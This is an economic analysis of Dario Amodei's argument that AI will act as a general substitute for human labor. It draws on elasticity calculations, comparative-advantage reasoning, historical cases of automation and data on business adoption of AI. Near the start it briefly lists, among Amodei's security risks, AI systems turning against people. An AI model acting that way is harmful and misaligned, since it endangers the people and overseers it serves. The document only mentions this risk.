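# Amodei's argument that AI is a general substitute for labor and that "this time is different"

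## What Amodei claims, and how economies adjusted to earlier automation

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes AI as "a general labor substitute for humans" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. He means that AI can replace human work in general, including newly created jobs, whereas earlier machines replaced people only in particular occupations.

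The essay appeared on January 26, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed massive job loss among the essay's specific warnings the same day. Amodei covers five kinds of risk, mostly about security, such as AI systems that turn on people or governments that use AI to seize power. The economic risk comes fourth, under the heading "Player piano". There he sets the security risks aside and asks what happens if AI simply takes part in the economy. He expects very fast growth, perhaps 10–20% a year, but worries about most people's prospects in that economy. He splits this worry into two problems, the displacement of workers and the concentration of wealth and power.

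Amodei's argument is about "powerful AI", which he expected soon but did not think existed yet. He defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer in every way a remote worker can. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when a good employee would. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies can run at once, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. Amodei wrote that such AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

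### The forecast that the essay defends

The labor passage is partly a reply to critics. In a May 2025 interview, Amodei said that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). That is the reporters' paraphrase. They quote him directly describing a scenario in which medicine and the economy flourish "and 20% of people don't have jobs". In a television interview the next day, which Maruf summarized in *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview*, he said that he had no exact timeline for when the jobs would become obsolete. The skills he had in mind were summarizing a document, turning a pile of sources into a report, and writing code, and he thought AI was already about as good at these as a smart college student.

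CNN (2025) objected that Amodei had cited no research for the 50% figure. His essay gives reasons to expect large displacement, but no calculation that leads to 50% rather than 20% or 80%. The wording has also changed. Axios used "wipe out", while in the essay Amodei recalls predicting that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, and later describes the same jobs as being "disrupted". A disrupted job may survive in altered form, so the mildest version of the forecast is much easier to fulfill than the one in the headlines.

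Amodei says people misread him in two ways. Some missed the time range he gave and thought he was describing the present, though he agrees that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs. Others, whom he does not name, accused him of the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that whatever machines do is lost to people. He responds by setting out the usual account of how labor markets absorb a new technology. He agrees with that account, then explains why he doubts it will hold for AI.

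### Three stages on the farm

Amodei uses farming as his example. In the first stage, machines make parts of the job more efficient. A better plow lets a farmer work more land in a day, so each farmer produces more and, according to Amodei, earns more.

In the second stage, machines take over whole parts of the job, as the seed drill did with sowing and the threshing machine with threshing. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* treats a job as a bundle of tasks, where AI can speed up a task, automate it, leave it unchanged or add a new one. A nurse, for example, does rounds, draws blood, charts vital signs and orders supplies. Software that does all the charting substitutes for the nurse in that task, but it complements the nurse in the other tasks if the hours it frees make that work more valuable. Because one machine can be both a substitute and a complement in the same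 job, knowing that AI can do most of an occupation's tasks is not enough to determine whether employers will want fewer people in it.

Amodei thinks that for a long time machines complemented farmers' labor more than they replaced it. Even when machines do 90% of a job, he writes, people can do ten times more of the remaining 10% and so produce ten times as much. He credits Jevons' paradox for the continued rise in farmers' wages, and perhaps even in their number. The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, applies the idea to law. If AI makes a lawyer ten times as productive, legal services become cheaper, people and businesses buy more of them, and the profession needs more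 lawyers.

The last step does not follow automatically. If each lawyer can do ten times the work, the profession needs more lawyers only if clients buy more than ten times as much legal work. That depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. An elasticity of 1.5 means that a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 1.5%. Elasticity is close to zero for goods that people need in a fairly fixed amount, such as salt.

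We can work this out for Amodei's 90% example by assuming that the machines cost next to nothing, wages stay the same and the product's price follows its labor cost. Each unit now takes a tenth of the labor, so the price falls to a tenth of its old level. With a constant elasticity *e*, the quantity sold rises by a factor of 10^*e*, so the total labor needed changes by a factor of 10^(*e* − 1). The last column of the table instead assumes that the machines cost a tenth of the old price for each unit, so the price falls only to a fifth.

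| Elasticity of demand | Quantity sold, free machines | Labor needed, free machines | Labor needed, machines at a tenth of the old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 of before | 0.22 of before |
| 1 | 10 times as much | the same | 0.5 of before |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much | 1.1 times as much |

The middle row is Amodei's case, in which people produce ten times the output with the same labor. If the price falls to a tenth, customers buy exactly ten times as much only if the elasticity of demand is exactly 1. They then spend the same total as before, all of it still goes to wages, and the same number of people have jobs. If elasticity is below 1, two thirds of the workers can lose their jobs even though people still do a tenth of every job. When the machines cost money too, employment holds steady only at a higher elasticity, about 1.4 in the last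 column.

The assumption of fixed wages is also generous. If the remaining workers get a raise, the price falls by less and customers buy less, so the gain from higher productivity is split between better pay and more jobs. Both can rise if demand is elastic enough, or if population and incomes are also growing, as they were for much of the industrial era. In the labor passage, Amodei gives no elasticity for software, law, finance or any other white-collar service. The second stage is therefore possible, but it depends on how elastic demand is, and it could differ between occupations.

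Farming may be a case of low elasticity of demand. People can eat only so much, however cheap bread becomes, and this alone would have pushed workers off the land before machines could do everything. Amodei places the steep fall in farm employment in a third stage, when combine harvesters, tractors and other equipment do all or almost all the work. The disruption can be serious for a time, but people then move to other jobs, at first operating machines in factories and later in offices.

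Amodei says that 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms and agriculture supplied 50–60% of employment in Europe. Both shares are now in the low single digits. He cites no source for these numbers, and the American starting figure is a share of residents while the European one is a share of workers. The numbers are best treated as rough magnitudes, but his argument requires only that most people once farmed, that very few do now, and that the rest found other work.

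Amodei rejects the lump-of-labor fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. He writes that the economy becomes able to do more with fewer people over time, and that the workers who are no longer needed go on to build something else. In his account, wages rise with output, and full employment returns after the disruption. The accusation that he commits the fallacy therefore does not fit the argument in his essay. He can accept that the amount of useful work is unlimited and still doubt that employers will need people to do it.

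### Where Amodei departs from the history

Amodei accepts that people have always recovered from such shocks, but he attributes this to each earlier technology having affected "only a small fraction of the full possible range of human abilities", which left people room to expand into new tasks. Farmers displaced by the combine harvester, for example, could take factory jobs that the machine could not do. He says in a note that even the computer, which far exceeds people in a few things such as arithmetic, lacks the vast majority of human cognitive abilities on its own.

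Some economists describe the break in similar terms. In *AI and the Economy*, a working paper from Wake Forest University, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) argues that machines historically substituted for physical effort and complemented human thinking, whereas AI increasingly substitutes for thinking too. He calls it "synthetic labor". But he also treats the ability to use AI as a new kind of human capital, meaning knowledge and skill that make a worker more productive. He suggests that many people will compete less with AI than with colleagues who use it well. An economist can therefore share Amodei's observation about cognitive work and still make a milder forecast.

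History cannot settle which explanation of the past recoveries is right. If every earlier technology was narrow and every earlier labor market recovered, as Amodei says, then the record fits his view that narrowness was what saved people. It fits equally well with the view that economies find work for people however broad the technology is. No earlier case separates the two, so the weight falls on his reasons for thinking that AI differs. He gives four:

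- Speed: AI is improving much faster than earlier technologies did, and people and labor markets are slow to adjust.
- Cognitive breadth: AI will cover a very wide range of human mental abilities, perhaps all of them, so it will disrupt similar occupations together and also be good at the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones.
- Slicing by cognitive ability: AI seems to be climbing from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top, so it may hit people of lower intellectual ability, which is harder to change than a profession.
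- Filling in the gaps: developers find the things a model does badly and train the next one on them, so the leftover tasks that used to keep people employed may not last.

The last of these matters for the 90% example. The second stage on the farm lasted as long as machines could not do the remaining 10% of the work. If developers close such gaps within months, as Amodei says they usually do, the second stage could be short even where demand is elastic.

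Amodei's four reasons support two different claims. The first is that the transition will be unusually painful compared with earlier ones. The second is that displaced workers may afterwards find no new work, or only work at very low pay. Speed supports only the first claim, and Amodei says explicitly that it does not in itself prevent an eventual recovery. Breadth supports both. His example for the transition is a graduate who cannot switch from finance to consulting or law because AI has disrupted all three at once. The second claim also depends on AI doing the new jobs, which gap-filling makes more plausible. Slicing would determine who suffers most, and because retraining does little for intrinsic ability, Amodei fears that the people affected could become a lasting "underclass".

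Amodei is more confident about the transition than about what follows it. He allows that events may go roughly as they did before, but says he "would bet pretty strongly against it". After answering several objections, he grants that the labor market may be resilient enough to adapt even to this, and maintains only that the short-term shock will be unprecedented in size. Early in the essay, he also warns that nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", which is hard to reconcile with a strong bet. Yet he describes his remedies as ways to buy time, because "in the end AI will be able to do everything". Most of his doubt in the labor passage is about how markets will respond, and little of it is about what AI will eventually be able to do.

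Amodei writes in the passage that AI is "likely to be different", and nothing there is as categorical as the usual slogan, "this time is different". The slogan is also absent from his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had drawn the contrast before in other words. Tech.co's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him on the television program *60 Minutes* as worrying that the effect on jobs would be broad and faster than with previous technology. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Boss Warns AI Job Losses Are Coming*, he was concerned that some people saw AI as "analogous to previous technological revolutions". In Platformer, an interviewer used the phrase "it's different this time" when asking the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards whether she rejected the idea.

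## Whether AI would also take the new jobs

Workers whose jobs disappear can move to similar jobs that have not been automated, or to new kinds of jobs. Amodei thinks AI's cognitive breadth could rule out both options. Finance, consulting and law are close alternatives for entry-level workers because they require similar general abilities, though different knowledge. If AI disrupts all three at once, these workers have to look for less similar work, and new kinds of jobs may not help them either. Amodei writes that AI increasingly matches "the general cognitive profile of humans", so it "will also be good at the new jobs" that normally follow automation.

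*Beyond Job Displacement*, by the MIT researchers Autor and Thompson, suggests why AI might be so broad. They think AI is new because it learns from examples, not because it does uniquely human things, as is commonly believed. Sowing and sewing were also uniquely human until machines did them. Older software needed a programmer to spell out each step, which left people the tasks they do well but cannot explain, such as making a persuasive argument. If AI no longer has this limit, people lose an advantage they used to have in almost any new occupation. It is less clear how soon AI could learn a newly created job, since there would be few examples to learn from.

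### New work since 1940

Amodei's argument faces a strong historical objection. About 60% of US employment in 2018 was in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. The figure comes from *New Frontiers*, a study by Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, who looked for job titles that the US Census Bureau had added to its index of occupations. A specialty is narrower than an occupation, so some of the 60% is work in new branches of old professions. Official recognition can also come late. Autor and Thompson say US statistical agencies did not recognize "sommelier" before 2010, though restaurants had employed sommeliers long before. Even with a generous allowance for relabeling, much of the work is new.

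The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modeled how new tasks restore demand for labor as automation moves existing tasks from people to machines. They call this the reinstatement effect. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), labor's share of income holds up as long as new tasks absorb workers faster than AI displaces them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) says the effect has tended to stabilize the labor market in the past but leaves open whether it will do so with AI.

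Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have a comparative advantage in new tasks, which is why new tasks help workers in their model. Suppose automation removes 10 of every 100 jobs and new tasks create 12. Employment grows if people do all the new work, but if AI does three quarters of it, people get only 3 new jobs to replace the 10 they lost. The record since 1940 is therefore evidence against Amodei's argument only if people keep their advantage in new tasks. It cannot show that they will, because for most of that period no machine could learn a new job from examples. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that current studies mostly cover existing occupations, so they do not settle the question either.

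New jobs can also be plentiful and badly paid. Under Autor and Thompson's "expertise framework", automation's effect on wages and employment depends on whether a machine takes over the difficult or the easy parts of a job. Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic and left accounting clerks with the harder problems. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so over about four decades the clerks' wages rose 39% while their employment fell 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over tracking and price calculations, which had been the difficult part. More people then qualified, and employment rose 175% while wages fell 13%. Across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation increase in the expertise a job required was associated with an 18% rise in wages.

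A recovery in the number of jobs would therefore not be enough to dispel Amodei's fear of a very-low-wage "underclass". Autor and Thompson expect valuable new expertise to emerge in the AI era, but perhaps too slowly, and often among people other than those who lost their jobs, just as few displaced factory workers became programmers. Their framework also depends on people still doing some part of the job, and they take seriously a second scenario in which human labor loses all its scarcity value. They are "highly confident" that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

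### Horses and perfect substitutes

Horses also gained new tasks for a long time. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that railways took over some of their work, but people found other uses for them until the internal combustion engine became a general substitute. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million by 1920. By 1960, only about 3 million farm horses and mules remained. The economist Wassily Leontief predicted that the role of people in production would shrink as the role of horses had, which was "first diminished and then eliminated" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

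Albrecht thinks the comparison is misleading. *Why Humans Are (Probably) Not Headed for the Glue Factory*, the International Center for Law & Economics' shortened version of his essay, cites Amodei's "general labor substitute" and objects that the argument depends almost entirely on assuming perfect substitution. Two inputs are perfect substitutes if an employer can always swap a unit of one for a fixed amount of the other. Whichever is cheaper then gets all the work, so anyone who assumes perfect substitution has already assumed the conclusion.

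Albrecht breaks the argument into steps that would all have to hold:

- AI has to do the tasks. He accepts that it already does many of them.
- Firms have to replace whole jobs. This is hard in work such as surgery or structural engineering, where one error can destroy the value of everything else, so a human supervisor may be worth the cost even if AI is very cheap.
- Customers have to spend the money they save on things that need little human labor. In the past they moved toward services, where workers receive a larger share of the value than in goods production.
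- Those services have to lose their human labor too, in every part of the economy at once.

He also points out that the most software-intensive industries pay 67% of their value to labor, compared with 55% in the least software-intensive. This shows that an industry can use a lot of software and still spend heavily on workers, but not that software caused the spending, since industries with many highly paid professionals may buy more software.

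The larger weakness is that Albrecht defines a collapse as labor demand falling to exactly zero. By that standard, even demand for horses did not collapse, since a few million were still on farms in 1960. Amodei is worried about declines that stop well short of zero. In Albrecht's example, AI takes over 85% of the economy, and the other 15% of spending goes to things that are at least 30% human labor. Labor's share of income is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. Autor and Thompson put today's share in industrialized economies at roughly 60%. At a 4.5% share, the economy would have to become about 13 times as large to keep workers' total pay level. That would take 27 years at 10% annual growth and 14 years at 20%, the range Amodei considers possible. Albrecht is right that pay can rise while labor's share falls, but with a share this low, that would take extraordinary growth.

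Amodei gives reasons to expect AI to become a near-perfect substitute for labor, but they concern what AI can do, and substitution also depends on costs. *AI and Scale* (2026) fits a model to computer vision and projects that automation will reach firms with 60% of US employment by 2035. In the model, labor's share first falls and then recovers, because the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap labor for AI as relative prices change, drops from above one to below one. AI can therefore spread widely while becoming a less close substitute for labor.

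### Weaknesses that developers can train away

New technologies often leave tasks that keep people employed, such as loading raw material into a machine that makes widgets. Amodei doubts that AI will leave such tasks to people for long, because developers train each new model on what the last one did badly. His example is early image models, which drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, a flaw that many people wrongly thought was permanent.

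For a short period in chess, teams of people and computers beat either alone, but computers then improved so much that human partners no longer helped. Autor and Thompson think customer service may now be following the same path.

AI has not displaced radiologists so far. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the CheXNet model detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists in 2017. Yet the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites official projections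 that employment in radiology will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis.

Radiologists stayed in work for several reasons. Besides reading scans, they consult with other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes perform procedures. Their caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made imaging cheaper and faster. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid also pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and training a better model would not change that rule. Radiology is good evidence that AI can match people at a job's best-known task without eliminating the job within a decade, but it is weaker evidence about AI that could do all the tasks. Christoph Herpfer, the economist who supplied the 10% figure, says most jobs should be reasonably safe in the medium run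 as long as AI does not become artificial general intelligence.

AI research is a harder test because it is the work that AI developers know best. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents, AI systems that do programming work on their own, complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the increase does not measure capability alone.

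The agents' success rates also varied widely by task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code that runs and serves models. If a job required one task of each kind and failures were independent, an agent would finish both without help only about 20% of the time, so employers would still need someone to do or fix the rest.

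Amodei anticipates this objection in a note to his essay. He grants that AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's, but says that models are advancing "fairly uniformly along every dimension", so an uneven profile "may not ultimately matter". The rising success rates fit his view. The gap between 79% and 25% does not refute it, because the weaker skill may be improving just as fast. Even if he is right, people would keep some work until AI was good enough at every skill that work requires, and how long that takes matters a great deal to someone looking for a job.

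### What comparative advantage would pay

Even if AI became better than people at everything, people could still have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from specializing and trading even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. The economics writer Noah Smith applied this principle to AI in 2024. He argued that computing power is limited, so its owners will use it where it is most valuable and leave other work to people, who could earn good wages.

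How much the new jobs would pay depends on the price of computing. Suppose an hour of AI computing does 1,000 times as much of a task as a person does in an hour. An employer can then replace an hour of human work with a thousandth of an hour of computing, so the hourly wage for that task cannot exceed a thousandth of the hourly price of computing. That limit is $0.002 an hour if computing costs $2 an hour, and $20 an hour if it costs $20,000.

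*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has the same fixed ratio in a model where AI and people are perfect substitutes. Output is *Y* = *K*^α(*H* + φ*a*)^(1 − α), where *K* is ordinary capital, *H* is human labor, *a* is AI capital, α is a constant between 0 and 1, and φ is the amount of labor that one unit of AI replaces. An extra unit of AI always adds φ times as much output as an extra unit of labor. If companies add AI but not ordinary capital, the wage and the return on AI fall together.

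Smith's argument therefore holds only if computing stays very expensive. Someone would need another use for the computer worth $20,000 an hour, and companies would have to be unable to add enough capacity to lower the price. A participant in *What about the horses*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that economists are used to treating the number of workers as fixed, which is reasonable for people in the short term but not for AI. Current prices do not suggest much scarcity either. Firms most exposed to AI replace a dollar of labor with about three cents of AI spending, according to *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), though this firm-level evidence does not show what happens to total employment.

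People could also move to work where AI is less productive. But to earn $20 an hour when computing costs $2 an hour, they would need work where an hour of computing gets at most a tenth as much done as an hour of their labor. AI would have to remain worse than people at something employers want, which Amodei doubts.

Amodei replies that the comparative advantage argument starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. Wages could then be very low, and even tiny transaction costs could make trade with people not worthwhile. The point about transaction costs holds even if computing is scarce. In the example above, a person's eight-hour day saves about 29 seconds of computing. If AI needs more than that to instruct the person and check the work, hiring the person loses money whatever the price of computing.

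Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, show that comparative advantage can fail in another way. They model production as a series of steps and let AI do several neighboring steps as a chain. A firm may then give AI a middle step that a person is relatively better at, because handing the work to the person and back would interrupt the chain.

Low dollar wages need not mean equally low living standards. If computing were the only cost of a product, its price would fall along with the wage, and an hour's pay would still buy as much of it as a person can make in an hour. The same may not hold for things that stay scarce, such as land. Falling prices also weaken the comparison with horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* concedes in the comments that AI could lower costs more broadly than tractors did, so it is less obvious that people's earnings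 would fall below what they need to live.

Economists have also modeled what happens to wages when automation is complete. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity. If automation is slow enough that people always have more complex tasks to move to, wages may rise forever. If human abilities have a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. They can start to fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation. Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed*, assumes that computing can do all economically valuable work. Wages then approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, which is the ceiling in the example above. People may still have jobs, but labor's share of income approaches zero as computing grows.

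*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a milder result, in which labor income can persist as the economy nears full automation if AI makes people productive enough in the few tasks that still need them, or if enough other capital accumulates. These models describe what would follow if Amodei were right about AI's reach, but they can't be used to test whether he is right, because each one assumes that reach.

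### Physical work and the human touch

Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, has no body, so people might move into physical work. He replies that machines already do much of this work, such as in manufacturing, and will soon do more, including driving. AI could also speed up the development of robots and then control them. He expects physical work to delay the disruption only briefly. He adds that even if AI disrupted only cognitive work, the shock would still be larger and faster than any before it.

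Amodei is less certain about work in which customers want a person. Many people tell him that AI is more patient than a therapist, and his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, found that Anthropic's model Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers. A radiologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed disagrees, saying that a computer cannot hold a crying patient's hand. These anecdotes show only that preferences differ. Amodei's better argument is that demand for the human touch would have to be large enough to provide "work for nearly everyone in the labor market".

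Some experimental evidence suggests that people value human work for its own sake. In a study that Albrecht cites, human-made artwork gained 44% in value when other people could not buy it, compared with 21% for AI-generated artwork. He argues that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, richer customers will spend more on things that feel scarce because a person made them.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, by Philip Trammell, gives an example in which scarcity protects labor completely. People's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)), where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* is the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services, but people tire of them as they get more. If *L* stays at 1 and prices reflect how much people value one more unit, human services receive 9% of spending when *K*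 is 1, 52% when it is 5 and 99% when it is 10.

According to Albrecht, Trammell nevertheless doubts that labor will keep its value, because AI can keep inventing new goods before people tire of the old ones. He compares this to the original Coca-Cola, whose share of the soda market fell from half to below 20% as other drinks appeared, even though many customers stayed loyal.

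## Whether the change is too fast, and who is hit first

AI has improved faster than most people can change occupations. Amodei says that in about two years, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. A student who began a four-year computer science degree in September 2022 enrolled two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time that student graduated in 2026, AI could do much of the work employers used to give junior programmers. Amodei thinks the pace may increase, because AI companies now use AI to help develop AI.

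Speed matters even if everyone eventually finds new work. Unemployment at any moment depends on how many people lose their jobs each year and how long they stay out of work. Suppose entry-level white-collar jobs are a tenth of all jobs, and AI eliminates half of them, or 5% of the total. The table shows the peak rise in unemployment.

| Period over which the jobs disappear | Six months to find new work | Two years to retrain and find new work |
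|---|---|---|
| Five years | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| One year | 2.5 points | 5 points |

The same number of people lose their jobs in all four cases, but the highest peak is ten times the lowest. Even that peak would raise unemployment from 4% to only about 9%, short of Amodei's 10–20%. Unemployment would reach his range only if entry-level white-collar jobs made up more than a tenth of all jobs, or if the displacement spread to other workers.

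Amodei infers only a painful transition from speed alone, and that calls for different policies than permanent unemployment does. Anthropic's (2026) economic policy framework, published in June, proposes temporary support for a passing shock and permanent measures for a lasting fall in the demand for labor. It describes the evidence on traditional government retraining as mixed, though shorter programs connected to particular employers have raised participants' incomes.

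### How quickly firms adopt AI

Firms often need far longer to make good use of a technology than engineers need to improve it. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reported that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened. They took roughly two more decades to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts throughout the building. At first, owners replaced the engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. That usually required a new building, and few owners would scrap an old factory that still made money.

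Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to follow a similar course. They use "normal" to include important technologies such as electricity and the internet. They argue that a model can do well on a test long before organizations have changed their procedures and met safety requirements, so they put the transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". In slides for a World Bank conference on the role of labor in a world with advanced AI, Narayanan predicts that "everything will change yet mostly stay the same".

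Amodei agrees that some firms will take years to adopt AI, and says this is why he allowed up to five years for the disruption of entry-level jobs, although he expects powerful AI sooner. He also argues that businesses are adopting AI faster than they adopted any earlier technology, and that startups will either help slow companies adopt it or take their customers.

His range allows for a delay of a few years but not of decades. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about diffusion, his forecast fails even if he is right about what AI can do. The point about startups only partly answers the history of electricity. A new company has no old factory to scrap, but new companies could also build electric factories from the start, and the changeover still took decades. Amodei's definition of powerful AI suggests a better answer. If AI can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, a company could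 give it an existing job without first redesigning the work.

People have certainly taken up AI quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, say that it spread faster than the personal computer and had at least 700 million weekly users by February. Estimates for businesses vary with the question and the sample:

- The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.
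- Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share rose from about 30% in February to 41% in October, as Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the same survey. For firms with fewer than 50 employees, it was 21–24%.
- More than half of the businesses in an index by the payments company Ramp paid for AI in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The index leaves out free tools and AI features in other software.
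- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI.

If the overall Census figure kept rising at the same rate, it would pass 50% in late 2029. That would be far faster than electricity, but the figure includes firms that use AI only slightly. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarizes a Census supplement in which 64% of the firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to do so. Executives who regularly use AI average only 1.5 hours a week, according to Yotzov and colleagues. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but people were using Claude for only 33%.

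Many firms may therefore be like factories that had replaced the steam engine but kept the belts. A few have gone further. About a fifth of all firms use AI, and AI has taken over some employee tasks at only about a tenth of those. Within that tenth, the share reporting that AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years.

### How long earlier recoveries took

Slow diffusion of AI would give people more time to adjust, but some earlier transitions were slow and still harsh. Economies as a whole have always recovered, but the people who lost their work often have not.

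Britain's handloom weavers made cotton cloth at home until power looms moved weaving into factories. The statistician George Henry Wood estimated that there were about 240,000 of them in both 1820 and 1830, 43,000 in 1850 and 10,000 in 1860. Their average earnings fell from about 20 shillings a week in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820 and just over 6 in 1830. Power looms can't explain all of the fall in pay, because Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820. Newcomers had also crowded into the trade, which was easy to learn. As power looms spread, they removed any chance that pay would recover, but it took another generation for most of the weavers to disappear.

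Wages in general also lagged behind the economy. The economic historian Robert Allen called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. In his 2009 paper of that name, Allen estimated that between 1800 and 1840 British output per worker rose 37% and the rate of profit doubled, while wages, adjusted for prices, stagnated. Wages began to keep up with productivity only around the middle of the century. Other historians, such as Gregory Clark, estimate larger wage gains. If Allen is right, someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 55 before wages in general began to recover.

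American telephone operators had a milder experience. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied how AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the US network between 1920 and 1940. When a city switched over, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50–80%. Later groups of young women were just as likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work grew. But the women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working a decade later.

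This history supports Amodei's fear of a painful transition more strongly than his own account of farming does. It also sets a high standard for calling a transition "unusually painful". A few years of high unemployment would be a severe shock, but no worse for the people affected than what happened to the weavers. AI could affect more people at once than the earlier cases did, depending on its breadth as well as its speed.

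### Whether people of lower ability lose first

Amodei worries that AI would overtake the weaker performers in many occupations before the stronger ones. He says that Anthropic's models have gone from "a mediocre coder" to a strong one and then a very strong one, and that the same progression is starting in other white-collar work. Those overtaken first would probably face the same problem in whatever profession they retrained for.

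Amodei compares this to skill-biased technological change, the theory that computers raised demand for highly skilled workers relative to others and so widened the wage gap. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, agrees that computers did not flatten economic hierarchies as people had hoped. Information became easier to get, but elite experts still made the important decisions. He thinks AI could reverse this by helping workers with less elite training make some of those decisions, for example in medical care.

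Some field evidence fits Autor's hope. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices and less skilled workers, while the most experienced agents gained very little. It therefore narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers, which is good for the weaker ones as long as the company still needs people to talk to customers. If a later model can do that job alone, the assistant will have been a step toward replacing the agents.

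In other settings, experts gain more. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) reports McCrory's finding that people who know more about a field succeed more often when they use Claude and recover more consistently from its errors. This is closer to the old skill bias, though it concerns knowledge, which people can acquire.

AI has first reached occupations whose workers tend to be better paid and more educated. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% in occupations where they saw almost no use of Claude, such as cooks, bartenders and dishwashers. They measured exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do and that people use it for, with more weight on automation. The exposed workers earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed.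 If AI is affecting less able workers first, it must be doing so mainly within occupations, for example by affecting weaker analysts before stronger ones.

Youth and entry-level status do not measure ability either. Jason Furman was a junior staff member at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in the 1990s and led it from 2013 to 2017. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that AI under senior direction could do 95% of his old junior job. He does not think AI could replace him as chair, and says this is not because he had become smarter. The chair spends most of the day in meetings, briefings and testimony, while junior staff mostly do analysis and writing on a computer. A fall in junior employment would therefore not confirm Amodei's claim about ability. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare people of the same age, experience and occupation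 who differ in how well they do the job.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

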